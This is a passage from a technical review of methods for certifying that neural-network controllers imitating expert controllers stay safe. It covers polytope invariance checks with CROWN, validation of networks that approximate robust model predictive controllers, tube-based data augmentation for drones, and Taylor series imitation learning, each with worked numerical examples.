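Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, do this for polytopes, which are sets with flat faces. One of their examples is an object with position x₁ and velocity x₂ that a force u accelerates:

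dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u.

No controller can keep the state in the square where both components lie between −1 and 1. At the corner (1, 1), the position increases whatever the force is. Other coordinates work better. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ and the coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the closed loop becomes

dy₁/dt = −y₁, dy₂/dt = −2y₂.

The set where y₁ and y₂ both lie between −½ and ½ is therefore forward invariant. In the original coordinates it is a parallelogram.

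Now suppose that this controller is the expert and that a network imitates it with an error e. The equations become dy₁/dt = −y₁ + e and dy₂/dt = −2y₂ − e. On the face y₁ = ½, the outward velocity is at most −½ + |e|, and on the face y₂ = ½ it is at most −1 + |e|. The opposite faces give the same limits, so the parallelogram stays invariant for errors of up to 0.5. The method checks a given network as follows:

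1. For each face, a program called CROWN encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the state that are valid over the whole face.
2. Interval arithmetic encloses the system's own dynamics over the same face.
3. Combining the two gives an upper bound on the outward velocity anywhere on the face.
4. If this bound is zero or negative on every face, the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

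The bounds on the network have to be linear functions, because constant bounds would miss how its output cancels other terms in the dynamics. On the face y₁ = ½, the expert's command is u = ½ + 4y₂, and the outward velocity is dy₁/dt = −1 − 4y₂ + u. The y₂ terms cancel, leaving −½. With constant bounds on each part, −1 − 4y₂ can reach 1 and u can reach 2.5, so the upper bound on the outward velocity would be 3.5 and the proof would fail.

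For polytopes with more faces than a box, Harapanahalli and Coogan add a coordinate for each extra pair of faces and use the relations between the coordinates to tighten the bounds. The number of checks grows with the number of faces. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces, while a grid with ten points per direction on one face would have 10⁴⁹ points. They report that the method scales to systems with more than 50 states. However, they included the condition on the faces in the training objective, so this result does not show that a network trained only to imitate would pass the checks.

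Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, take the controller as given, as a regulator would when certifying a manufacturer's product. They train a second, invertible network that transforms the state space so that a simple box becomes a likely invariant set. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that every state in the box is still in the box one sampling period later. If it succeeds, transforming the box back gives a curved invariant set in the original space. A separate check must show that this set contains no unsafe states.

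The method found an invariant set for all 45 test systems, while the comparison method found none. This comparison is weak because Song and colleagues adapted the other method from a problem in which the controller may change during the search.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses a similar containment test. In one example, the program's enclosure of the states reachable after 23 steps lay inside its enclosure for 22 steps, so the 22-step enclosure was forward invariant.

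When a proof fails for the whole safe set, it may still hold for part of it. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) start from a learned barrier function that may be wrong in places and search for a region where it is valid. Because their systems evolve in discrete steps, a state could jump from this region to a separate one where the learned function also indicates safety, so their algorithm also checks that no such jump is possible.

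A failed proof does not mean that the controller is unsafe. α,β-CROWN can return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false" if its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time. The expert's margin leaves room for loose bounds, even though the final proof does not refer to the expert. In the parallelogram example, a network with a true error of 0.2 still passes if the bounds overstate the error by up to 0.3.

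The same tools can check an imitation error bound over a region if the expert has an explicit formula. For a quadratic program with one constraint and no input limits, that formula contains only products, a division and a maximum, which α,β-CROWN can handle. These methods all treat the controller as a function of the state, so applying them to a controller with a camera would require a model of the camera that the verifier can process.

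### Choosing the expert before the learner exists

The engineer must choose φ, a and b before training but can measure L and M only afterward. A larger φ can also make the expert and the network steeper, which then requires an even larger φ.

The requirement from the theorem's proof shows when this cycle has a solution. For α(h) = h, it is

φ ≥ 2L(Lr₁ + M)/m,

where m is the smallest slope of h near the boundary. Suppose that L = 2 + φ, so every unit of φ adds one unit of steepness, and that m = 1. With r₁ = 0.01 and M = 0.05, the requirement becomes

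φ ≥ 0.28 + 0.18φ + 0.02φ²,

which holds for any φ between about 0.35 and 40. With r₁ = 0.05 and M = 0.3, it becomes φ ≥ 1.6 + φ + 0.1φ², which no positive φ satisfies. In that case a stronger expert can never catch up with the extra steepness it causes, and the engineer needs denser data or a better fit.

The theorem remains valid despite the circularity, because its conditions apply to the finished controller. If the trained network misses its targets for L and M, the engineer can start again with larger margins, but this process may never end.

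Limiting the network's weights keeps L down but may raise M. Suppose the expert's actions at two data points 0.1 apart differ by 0.8, while the limit on L allows the network's actions to differ by only 0.4. The imitation error is then at least 0.2 at one or both of the points.

### Boundary states where the input has no effect

The margins also make it harder for the expert program to have a solution. At boundary states where L_g h is zero, a solution exists only if L_f h(x) ≥ a.

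Such states are often unavoidable. Suppose g is constant and the system has fewer inputs than state components, as the pendulum does. Then some direction p is perpendicular to the effect of every input. The theorem assumes a closed and bounded boundary, so some boundary state lies furthest in the direction p. The gradient of h at that state is parallel to p, so L_g h is zero there. For the pendulum, p is the angle axis, and L_g h is zero at the boundary states with the largest and smallest angles. The argument does not apply to the simulated car, because the effect of its forward speed depends on its heading.

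The pendulum shows how much margin the drift can provide. Take

h = 0.71 − √3·θ² − 2θω − √3·ω²,

where ω is the angular velocity. This is an ellipse of the kind that Cosner and colleagues used, and its largest angle is 45 degrees. At that angle L_g h = 0, ω is about −0.45, and the drift raises h at a rate of 0.82. The program therefore has a solution there only if a ≤ 0.82.

According to the proof, a must be at least r₁ + r₂ times the sum of three Lipschitz constants. For φ = 2 and α(h) = h, I estimate that the constants are about 5.5 for L_f h, 2.8 for α(h) and 35.5 for φ‖L_g h‖², which sum to about 44.

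The program therefore has a solution at this state only if r₁ + r₂ is below about 0.019. For φ = 10, the constants' sum rises to about 186 and the limit falls to 0.0044, so a stronger expert needs denser data just to remain well defined.

Leaving troublesome states out of the data increases r₁, which raises the required a and b at the remaining points. It is better to choose an h for which the drift is strong enough at the troublesome states, or for which the input has some effect everywhere on the boundary, as with the heading term for the car.

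### Why the lower bounds do not contradict the theorem

The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to learning from recorded expert trajectories under unknown dynamics. The safety theorem instead assumes accurate imitation at every boundary state, including those the expert would never visit.

Recordings with x₁ = 0 cannot tell their two two-dimensional systems apart, but querying the expert at a single boundary state can. If the safe set is the disc of radius 1 around the origin, then at the boundary state (1, 0) one expert commands u₁ = −1.25 and the other commands u₁ = 0.9375.

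A controller that matches the right expert to within 0.1 at (1, 0) brings x₁ from 1 to between −0.1 and 0.1 in one step. The same controller may still react wrongly near the origin, so that small deviations in x₁ grow exponentially there. As the state approaches the edge of the disc, the accurate commands push it back. Errors can therefore compound just as the lower bound describes while the state remains in the safe set. (These systems move in discrete steps, so a full proof would also have to show that no step jumps across the region near the boundary where the controller is accurate.)

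The expert program supplies knowledge of the dynamics because it contains f and g. Recordings of a careful human driver cannot replace it, because they contain little information about the commands needed at the edge of the road. With such data alone, the theorem does not protect against the errors that compound as the car drifts toward the edge.

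## Neural networks that imitate robust predictive controllers

The barrier theorem requires accurate imitation at every boundary state, which is hard to establish when the state has many components. If the expert is a model predictive controller, an engineer can use a statistical test instead. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues design an expert that tolerates any input error up to a chosen size η. They simulate the network from random starting states to test whether its imitation error stays below η.

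### How a predictive controller satisfies its constraints

A model predictive controller uses a discrete-time model, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). At each step it computes a sequence of N inputs that minimizes a predicted cost. Every input in the sequence must stay within the actuator limits, every predicted state must satisfy the state constraints, and the last predicted state must lie in a terminal set. The controller applies the first input, measures the new state and repeats the optimization.

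The terminal set is a region around the target where a simple feedback law, the terminal controller, satisfies all constraints and keeps the state in that region forever. Without this set, a plan could satisfy the constraints up to its last step and still end too close to a wall to stop in time.

The terminal set also ensures that if the controller has a valid plan now and the system moves as predicted, it will have a valid plan at the next step. It can form that plan by dropping the first input of the current one and adding the terminal controller's action at the end. The states that have a valid plan therefore form a forward invariant set, called the feasible set. This set serves as the safe set, but the engineer does not have to find a function h that describes it.

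Planning is slow for nonlinear systems because the solver improves the plan over many iterations, each of which simulates the whole plan at least once. It is also hard to prove in advance how long the solver will take.

### Tightening the constraints step by step

An input error moves the system away from its predicted state, so the shifted plan may no longer be valid. A robust controller prevents this by planning with stricter constraints than the real ones.

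Take a position on a line with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the rule x ≤ 1 and input errors of up to η = 0.05. If the controller plans to be at x = 1 after one step, an error could take it to 1.05, so the limit for that step has to be 0.95. Later steps need more room because more errors can occur before the system reaches them. But the controller can also correct earlier errors. Suppose some feedback law shrinks any deviation from the plan to 0.8 of its size at each step. The limit for the state k steps ahead is then 1 − s_k, where

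s_k = η(1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8^(k−1)) = η(1 − 0.8^k)/(1 − 0.8).

The first three values are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.122, and s_k never exceeds 0.25.

This is exactly enough room to keep the shifted plan valid. Suppose the old plan satisfies x ≤ 1 − s_k at its k-th step, and after one step an error has moved the system by at most η. If the new plan follows the old one and corrects this deviation, at most 0.8^(k−1)·η remains at the same future moment. That moment is now k − 1 steps ahead, so the limit there has risen from 1 − s_k to 1 − s_(k−1). This increase is 0.8^(k−1)·η, the same as the largest deviation that can remain.

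Hertneck and colleagues use the same formula with a contraction factor calculated for the specific system. They also tighten the input limits to leave room for the error and the corrections, and they require the terminal set to absorb the deviation that remains at the end of the plan. The feedback law only has to exist. Their controller never applies it, because planning again gives a solution at least as good.

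The corrections make a large difference. An older kind of tightening ignores them and assumes that a deviation is multiplied at every step by the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If this constant is 1.1 and the plan has 180 steps, the last constraint must be tightened by about 280 million times the error. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that, in their example, such a method would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

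### Training and checking the network

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose η and design the robust controller. If the terminal set cannot absorb the remaining deviation, reduce η.
2. Compute the controller's action at many states and train a network on these pairs.
3. Simulate the system under the network from random feasible states until it reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller can take over.
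4. At every state along each run, compare the network's action with the expert's. The run passes if no difference exceeds η.
5. If too few runs pass, improve the training and repeat the check.

A run that passes the check is a run of the robust controller with tolerable input errors, so the expert's guarantee applies to it. The check uses the states the network itself reaches, which avoids the gap between training error and execution error.

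In 2018, Hertneck and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated chemical reactor. Its state is a temperature and a concentration, which must both stay within 0.2 of an unstable operating point. The input is the coolant flow, which can range from 0 to 2. They chose η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of that range. The controller planned 180 steps of 0.1 seconds each. From their constants, I calculate that the tightening grows from 0.2% of the allowed deviation at the first step to 27% at the last.

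A grid of states provided 1.6 million training pairs for a small network, whose two largest layers had 50 units each. Of 34,980 simulated runs, 99.87% passed the check. The expert took 0.71 seconds per action on average, but actions were 0.1 seconds apart, so it could not have controlled the reactor in real time on that computer. The network took 3 milliseconds, which is over 200 times faster. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

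Researchers still use this scheme. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, fix the error bound first, tighten the constraints to match, and alternate between training and checking until the network meets the bound with high probability. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives conditions under which a network satisfies a prescribed error bound. If these conditions hold at every state along the trajectory, the expert's feasible set stays forward invariant under the network. The paper also gives a probabilistic version of this result for random disturbances.

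### What the validation runs prove

Let μ be the unknown probability that a run from a random starting state passes, and let μ̃ be the fraction that passed among p independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2pε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε shows that, with confidence 1 − δ,

μ ≥ μ̃ − √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

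For the reactor, δ = 0.01 and p = 34,980, so the square root is 0.0087. Subtracting it from 0.9987 gives 0.99. So, with 99% confidence, the network keeps the reactor safe for at least 99% of starting states.

The inequality is loose when failures are rare. If all of 10,000 runs pass, it guarantees a pass rate of only about 98.4% at 99% confidence. A direct calculation guarantees about 99.95%, because at any lower true pass rate μ, the chance that all 10,000 runs pass, μ^10,000, is below 1%. For the reactor, where roughly 45 runs failed, an exact binomial calculation raises the guaranteed rate from 99% to about 99.8%.

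The stated confidence applies to a single test with a fixed number of runs. Hertneck and colleagues add runs until the test succeeds and retrain the network if it never does, and each further attempt is another chance to accept a bad network by luck. Engineers can correct for this by requiring higher confidence for each attempt. To allow for 100 attempts, they would use δ = 0.0001 instead of 0.01, which less than doubles the number of runs needed for the same ε.

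The number of runs needed to guarantee a given pass rate does not depend on the number of state components. Ten thousand successful runs guarantee the same pass rate for a reactor with two state components as for a flying robot with 12, whereas the number of points needed to cover a boundary grows exponentially with the number of components.

But the pass rate holds only for starting states from the distribution used in the test, so a different distribution requires a new test. Hertneck and colleagues drew their starting states uniformly from the feasible set. The failures could all lie in one small region, and if operators usually restart the reactor there, the network might fail almost every time.

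The guarantee also doesn't cover a changed system. If deposits on the pipes weaken the cooling, the real reactor no longer follows the f used in the simulations. The network's imitation error may already use up the whole tolerance η, leaving none for errors in the model f.

### A robot arm with a less strict test

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) changes the test to allow for model errors. It compares the predicted next states under the network's and the robust controller's actions, instead of the actions themselves. The controller tolerates a shift of up to w in the next state, and the model can be wrong by up to w_model, so a run passes if the network's action never shifts the predicted next state by more than w − w_model.

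The new test is also less strict, because the same input error matters more at some states than at others. In the reactor, the effect of the coolant flow is proportional to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant, so the same flow error changes the temperature 6.7 times as much at the hot end of the permitted range as at the cold end. A single limit η on the input error has to be small enough for the hot end, whereas a limit on the next state allows larger input errors at the cold end.

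The team applied the method to four joints of a KUKA industrial robot arm. They first ran the robust predictive controller without a network. It computed a new plan every 400 milliseconds, while a simple feedback law made corrections 1,000 times per second. To set the margin, the team compared measured movements with predictions. The largest discrepancy was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle.

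The network replaced a version of this controller that planned every 40 milliseconds and only had to keep the arm from hitting itself. Its inputs were the arm's eight state components and the target's three coordinates. It had 20 hidden layers and about five million parameters, and the team trained it on about 50 million examples. It computed an action in 1 millisecond, about 200 times faster than the optimization. With the network, the arm responded to a new target within 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 for the original controller.

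However, the network failed validation. Only about 90% of sampled states met the criterion, and a run passes only if every state in it does. If the states in a run were independent, a 20-step run would pass only 12% of the time. Nubert and colleagues therefore had no high-probability guarantee for whole runs. They saw no failures in the experiments they report, but the commands sometimes exceeded the joint acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to measurement noise, which the strong feedback law amplified.

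The number of state components matters for training, even though it does not affect the number of validation runs. A grid of fifty million examples in 11 dimensions has only about five points per dimension.

### Training data from the tube

One way to need fewer examples is to concentrate them where the system will actually go. Robust tube predictive control, a related method, provides this information. It plans an undisturbed path and applies

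u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the planned state and input and K is a fixed matrix. The engineer computes a set Z of deviations such that a deviation in Z stays in Z at the next step under every disturbance up to the assumed size. Z is therefore robustly forward invariant for the deviation from the plan. Moving Z along the planned path gives a tube that contains the real trajectory. In the example on the line, Z is the interval from −0.25 to 0.25, since 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25.

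*Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) uses the tube as a model of the states that a disturbed system may visit. At each step of a demonstration, the method picks extra states in the tube and computes the action for each with the formula above, which takes one matrix multiplication instead of a new optimization. The extra data also give the network examples of how to react to deviations, which the demonstrations in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction lacked.

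In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, Tagliabue and How (2023) tested the method on a simulated drone with eight state components. They approximated Z by a box and used either the centers of its 16 faces or its 256 corners as extra states. The drone had to fly a figure eight for seven seconds. A run succeeded if the drone never violated a state constraint.

Without wind, every method they compared eventually succeeded. With a wind-like force of 25% to 30% of the drone's weight, which the demonstrations did not include, the results were as follows:

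| Training method | Success rate in wind |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% |
| Behavior cloning, extra states from 5% of the tube's width | 53.5% |
| DAgger | 97.6% |
| DAgger with random disturbances during training | 99.1% |
| Behavior cloning, extra states from the whole tube | 99.9–100% |

The whole-tube method succeeded with one demonstration, while the other methods in the table had 20 to 30. Using only a narrow part of the tube scored low, which shows that the extra states have to reach as far as the disturbances do.

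On a real drone, a network trained from one simulated demonstration withstood wind from leaf blowers. On the onboard computer, it ran 280 times faster than the optimization. In another flight test, with wind and a hanging load, an ordinary predictive controller violated its position constraints, but the robust expert and the networks trained on it did not.

Researchers have also applied the method to much harder control problems. In *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*, Tagliabue and How (2022) extended it in simulation to a drone with a camera, using a 3D model of the surroundings to help generate the extra data. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network for a flying robot that weighs 750 milligrams and beats its wings 330 times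 per second. They trained it first on data from the tube, then with a few rounds of DAgger.

The robot performed ten somersaults in 11 seconds. While it darted back and forth between two points in a wind of 1.6 metres per second, its typical position error was 4.6 centimetres, about 60% more than in still air. When the team deliberately made the robot's forces differ from the commanded forces by 33%, the error was 4.7 centimetres. The computer, power supply and tracking cameras were all separate from the robot.

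None of these experiments proves that the learned controller is safe. The tube describes where the expert's feedback law keeps the system, and the system can leave it if the network deviates too far from that law. In principle, an engineer can count the imitation error as part of the disturbance when computing Z, but then has to check that the trained network's error stays within the assumed limit. The tubes for the drone and the flapping robot also came from random simulations, which may have missed the worst disturbance.

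### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Hertneck and colleagues' test leaves some starting states from which the network may fail, and the operator doesn't know which ones. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid this problem by checking the network at every step. Their network outputs a complete plan instead of a single action, and their algorithm always keeps another plan in reserve:

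1. Simulate the network's plan from the current state. Check that it satisfies all constraints and ends in the terminal set.
2. If it does, choose whichever of the network's plan and the stored plan has the lower predicted cost. Otherwise, choose the stored plan.
3. Apply the first action of the chosen plan.
4. Drop this action, add the terminal controller's action at the end, and store the result for the next step.

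For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 6 metres per second squared and updates its plan every half second. At 60 metres from a wall, the network proposes holding the speed for half a second and then braking. The car would stop after 43 metres, so the algorithm accepts the plan. At 50 metres, the network proposes holding the speed for another second. The car would then need 53 metres to stop, so the algorithm rejects it and uses the stored plan, which now starts with braking and stops the car after 33 metres.

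The proof uses the same shifting argument that shows a predictive controller continues to have a valid plan. If the chosen plan is valid now, the stored one is valid at the next step. The guarantee is deterministic and doesn't depend on the imitation error. Even if the network outputs nonsense, the system violates no constraints, because it follows the last accepted plan into the terminal set.

The network's quality still determines how often the algorithm uses the network's plans. Hose and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate a robust controller with tightened constraints, so that a slightly inaccurate copy of a plan usually remains valid. For a simulated quadcopter with ten state components flying near a wall, they used 9.6 million examples, which again amounts to about five grid points per dimension. The network's plan was valid for only 72% of test states.

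When the quadcopter always followed the network, 84.8% of runs were safe. With the check, all runs were safe, and the quadcopter followed the stored plan at about 8% of steps. In one example, the unchecked quadcopter hit the wall after 1.1 seconds. With the check, the algorithm rejected the network's plans at three steps shortly before that time, and the quadcopter avoided the wall.

In one version of the reactor, the controller used the stored plan at almost half of all steps, nearly always because that plan had a lower predicted cost. Frequent use of the stored plan therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network is dangerous.

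Producing and checking a plan for the quadcopter took about 0.2 milliseconds, thousands of times faster than solving the full optimization. This comparison somewhat favors the network, because the solver started from scratch each time instead of from its previous solution. But even a single solver iteration took ten times as long as the network and the check together.

The method has two main requirements, a valid initial plan and an exact model. Finding a valid plan is easy if the system starts at rest, but *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that it may otherwise require solving the original optimization. The model matters because the stored plan may no longer be valid if, for example, a gust moves the quadcopter away from its predicted state. Hose and colleagues list model errors as a topic for future work. Tightening the constraints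 could leave room for such errors but would shrink the feasible set.

### Comparison with the barrier argument

| | Barrier theorem | Validated network | Network with stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuous | Discrete | Discrete |
| Guarantee | Deterministic, for a slightly enlarged set | Probabilistic, over starting states | Deterministic |
| Where imitation must be accurate | Near the boundary of the safe set | At every state on the way to the terminal set | Nowhere, as far as safety is concerned |

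The predictive guarantees already account for the delay between updates, for which the barrier theorem needs an extra margin, but they hold only at the moments when the controller acts. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and updates its plan ten times per second moves two metres between updates, and it may violate the constraints during that interval unless the engineer tightens them further.

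The test by Hertneck and colleagues rejects a run if the imitation error exceeds η even once, including far from any constraint, where the barrier theorem would allow the error. The test is this strict partly because their guarantee also covers settling near the target. Safety alone doesn't require this, because a simulated run that reaches the terminal set without violating a constraint is safe however large the imitation error was. Checking the error is still useful when the simulation is inexact, because it shows how much of the expert's margin remains for model errors.

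With a stored plan, the network does not have to be accurate, but the algorithm needs the current state to simulate the plan. A car with only a camera would first have to estimate its position and speed. The barrier theorem does not require the current state at run time, but barrier-based filters that correct actions while the system runs do.

Statistical validation also works for networks that imitate a barrier-based expert. Cosner and colleagues' pendulum runs come close to such a test, but they used a fixed grid of starting states and stopped after one second. Random starting states would allow a bound on the failure rate within that second. The bound would extend to all later times only if each run ended in a set where some controller provably keeps the pendulum safe, and that controller then took over.

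## Guarantees that the learned trajectory stays near the expert's

Barrier functions and robust predictive controllers keep the state inside a set. Another way to transfer safety is to keep the learned controller's trajectory near the expert's. If the learned trajectory always stays within a distance ρ of the expert's, and the expert always stays more than ρ away from any unsafe state, the learned controller is safe. With the same bound ρ, if h changes by at most K per unit of distance and the expert keeps h ≥ Kρ, the learned controller keeps h ≥ 0.

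This kind of guarantee also covers performance. If a car is always within 0.1 metres of where a good driver would be, it arrives at almost the same time. Forward invariance alone does not ensure this, because a car that stops in its lane and never moves again also satisfies it.

### Closed loops that pull trajectories together

A small ρ is possible only if the expert's closed loop brings separated trajectories back together. Incremental input-to-state stability makes this precise. Let x_t(ξ, d) be the state after t steps when the expert drives the system from the starting state ξ and a disturbance d_k adds to its action at each step k. The closed loop has the property if, for all starting states and disturbances,

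‖x_t(ξ₁, d) − x_t(ξ₂, 0)‖ ≤ β(‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖, t) + γ(max over k < t of ‖d_k‖).

The left side is the distance between a disturbed trajectory and an undisturbed one. The term β limits how much of their initial distance can remain after t steps, and shrinks to zero as t grows. The term γ limits how far the disturbances can push the trajectories apart. It increases with the size of the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. Because γ does not depend on t, small disturbances cause only a small separation however long the run lasts. Incremental input-to-state stability compares a disturbed trajectory with every other trajectory, while the ordinary version compares it only with the system's resting point.

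In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the expert u = −0.2x, an initial distance shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step, so β is 0.8^t times that distance. The effects of disturbances of size d add up to at most d(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5d, so γ(d) = 5d.

In continuous time, engineers often establish the property through contraction. A closed loop contracts at rate λ if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Suppose that an action error of size ε changes the state's velocity by at most Gε. The distance z between a disturbed and an undisturbed trajectory then satisfies

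dz/dt ≤ −λz + Gε,

so two trajectories that start together never separate by more than Gε/λ. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, derive an inequality with a free parameter, and its best value gives this same limit.

### The error that training does not measure

The learned controller's trajectory is a trajectory of the expert's closed loop with the imitation errors as disturbances. Both controllers start from the same state, so β is zero, and the gap between their trajectories is at most

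γ(largest imitation error on the learned controller's trajectory).

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from this bound and points out that it is difficult to use because training measures the error only on the expert's trajectory. The error on the learned controller's trajectory depends on how far that controller has strayed from the expert's trajectory, which is the distance the bound is meant to limit.

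They avoid this circularity by using a tube of radius ρ around the expert's trajectory. Suppose the imitation error everywhere in the tube is small enough that γ(error) is at most ρ. The gap between the learned and expert trajectories starts at zero. If the gap has stayed within ρ so far, every error so far occurred at a state in the tube, so the gap at the next step is also at most ρ. By induction, the learned trajectory never leaves the tube.

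### Matching slopes as well as actions

The remaining task is to bound the error throughout the tube using data from its center line. Taylor series imitation learning does this by training the network to match the expert's actions and their derivatives.

Take the common case γ(d) = Cd. Let e₀ be the largest imitation error on the expert's trajectory and e₁ the largest difference between the two controllers' slopes there. (With several states and inputs, the slope is a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian.) If each controller's slope changes by at most S per unit of distance, the imitation error within ρ of the trajectory is at most e₀ + e₁ρ + Sρ². The learned controller therefore stays in the tube if

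C(e₀ + e₁ρ + Sρ²) ≤ ρ.

For the expert u = −0.2x at rest at x = 0, C is 5. The learned controller u = −0.1x + 0.01 has e₀ = 0.01, e₁ = 0.1 and S = 0, so the condition becomes 0.05 + 0.5ρ ≤ ρ, or ρ ≥ 0.1. This bound is exact, because the learned controller settles at x = 0.1. The controller u = 0.01 has the same e₀ but a slope error e₁ of 0.2, so no ρ satisfies the condition, and x grows forever.

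Curvature makes the requirement stricter. If S = 0.1, the smallest possible ρ for the first controller rises to about 0.113. If S = 0.5, no ρ works unless e₀ falls to 0.005.

The training loss for n demonstrations is

(1/n) Σ over demonstrations of (1/(p+1)) Σ from j = 0 to p of max over t of ‖∂ʲk_θ(x_t) − ∂ʲk(x_t)‖,

where k is the expert, k_θ the learned controller and ∂ʲ the j-th derivative with respect to the state. With p = 0, the loss compares only actions, and with p = 1 it also compares slopes.

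The number of derivatives the network must match depends on how quickly γ shrinks for small errors. Consider dx/dt = u with the expert u = −x³. A constant error of 0.001 moves its resting point from 0 to 0.1, because the expert hardly reacts to small deviations. The controller u = x³ has the same value, slope and second derivative as the expert at x = 0 and differs only in the third derivative, but it drives the state away from 0. If γ(d) shrinks like d^(1/r) with r ≥ 1, the theorem by Pfrommer and colleagues requires matching derivatives up to an order p with p + 1 > r. The cubic expert has r = 3, so p must be at least 3. When γ is linear, r = 1 and matching slopes is enough.

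In the theory's easier case, γ shrinks faster than linearly and matching the actions alone is enough. This case hardly applies to control-affine systems. Wherever g is nonzero, some small action errors shift the next state in proportion to their size, so γ cannot shrink faster than linearly.

The theorem assumes that both controllers are smooth and that the errors on the expert's trajectory are small enough. For linear γ, it guarantees a gap of at most 4C·max(e₀, e₁), provided this value exceeds neither 1/(2CS) nor ½. The direct condition above is less conservative.

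### What the demonstrations have to contain

Computing the loss requires the expert's derivatives, which ordinary recordings do not contain. If the expert is a program, an engineer can estimate them by running it at slightly shifted states. For a flying robot with 12 state components, this takes 12 extra evaluations per data point, far fewer than covering an 11-dimensional boundary would take. These estimates also supply the information whose absence causes the exponential lower bounds for learning from recorded trajectories.

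Pfrommer and colleagues convert their result into a statistical guarantee for new starting states. The guarantee assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert almost exactly on the data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the gap below ρ with probability 1 − δ grows as 1/(ρ^r·δ). Halving ρ takes twice as many demonstrations when γ is linear (r = 1) and eight times as many for the cubic expert (r = 3).

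These formulas describe how the requirement grows, but they do not give usable numbers. The underlying bound contains the ratio of network parameters to demonstrations, multiplied by a constant. The paper states only that this constant is below a million. For one network in the experiments, which has about 275,000 parameters, the bound would be vacuous with fewer than about four million demonstrations even if the constant were 1.

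The experiments used far fewer. One compared losses with p = 0, 1 and 2 on a ten-dimensional system with an adjustable γ. Matching more derivatives made the gap smaller, and each loss began to fail near the value of r that the theory predicts. Other experiments trained networks to imitate expert controllers for simulated walking and running robots. Behavior cloning that also matched the expert's slopes did as well as DAgger and DART, or nearly as well, on every task, without their extra data collection. These experts were networks with kinks, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, and the experiments measured task reward, not the largest distance from the expert or how close the robot came to danger.

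### Adding a layer against disturbances

So far, the learned controller and the expert act on the same system. On a real machine, model errors and noise separate the trajectories even if the imitation is perfect. Gahlawat and colleagues split the total gap into two parts:

1. the distance between the expert and the learned controller when both drive the model, and
2. the distance between the learned controller's trajectory on the model and the real system's trajectory.

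By the triangle inequality, the total gap between the learned and expert trajectories is at most the sum of its two parts. Taylor series imitation learning limits the first part. An adaptive controller that needs no training addresses the second. It estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states, filters out rapid changes in the estimate, and subtracts the result from the learned action. More demonstrations reduce only the first part of the gap.

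The second layer of the combined bound requires stronger assumptions than the first. The contraction assumption covers the expert's closed loop, but the adaptive controller requires the learned controller's closed loop to contract too. Gahlawat and colleagues argue that a designer could use the controllers' smoothness to account for this difference, but they do not work out that design. The adaptive controller also requires the learned controller's trajectories to stay bounded. Gahlawat and colleagues ensure this by comparing them only with expert trajectories from the training data.

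The bound limits only the average distance at each moment, so an individual run can stray further. The imitation guarantee holds only with high probability, so turning it into a bound on the average also requires a limit on the gap in the runs where it fails. Otherwise, a few enormous gaps could dominate the average.

In a simulation with four state components, the team trained a network on 20 trajectories and tested it in 100 runs. The network followed the expert well on the undisturbed model. Disturbances that grew with the distance from the origin made it unstable, and the adaptive controller restored stability.

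### A safety term that training may not satisfy

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, include safety in the training itself. Their safe region consists of linear limits c·x ≤ d. For each expert state, they compute the next state z that the model predicts under the learned controller, then add a penalty to the loss if

c·z + ‖c‖·ρ·√(m/δ) > d.

Here m is the number of limits, δ is the acceptable risk at that step, and ρ is the assumed root-mean-square distance between the real and predicted states. The margin has to be larger than ρ because ρ is an average over runs, and a fraction δ of them could lie ρ/√δ from the prediction while the rest match it exactly. With two limits and a risk of 5%, the margin is 6.3ρ.

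The rest of the loss is a more demanding version of Taylor series imitation. The network has to match the expert both at each data point and under the worst distribution of states near it. Since the expert's actions at those nearby states are unknown, the method approximates them from the expert's derivatives.

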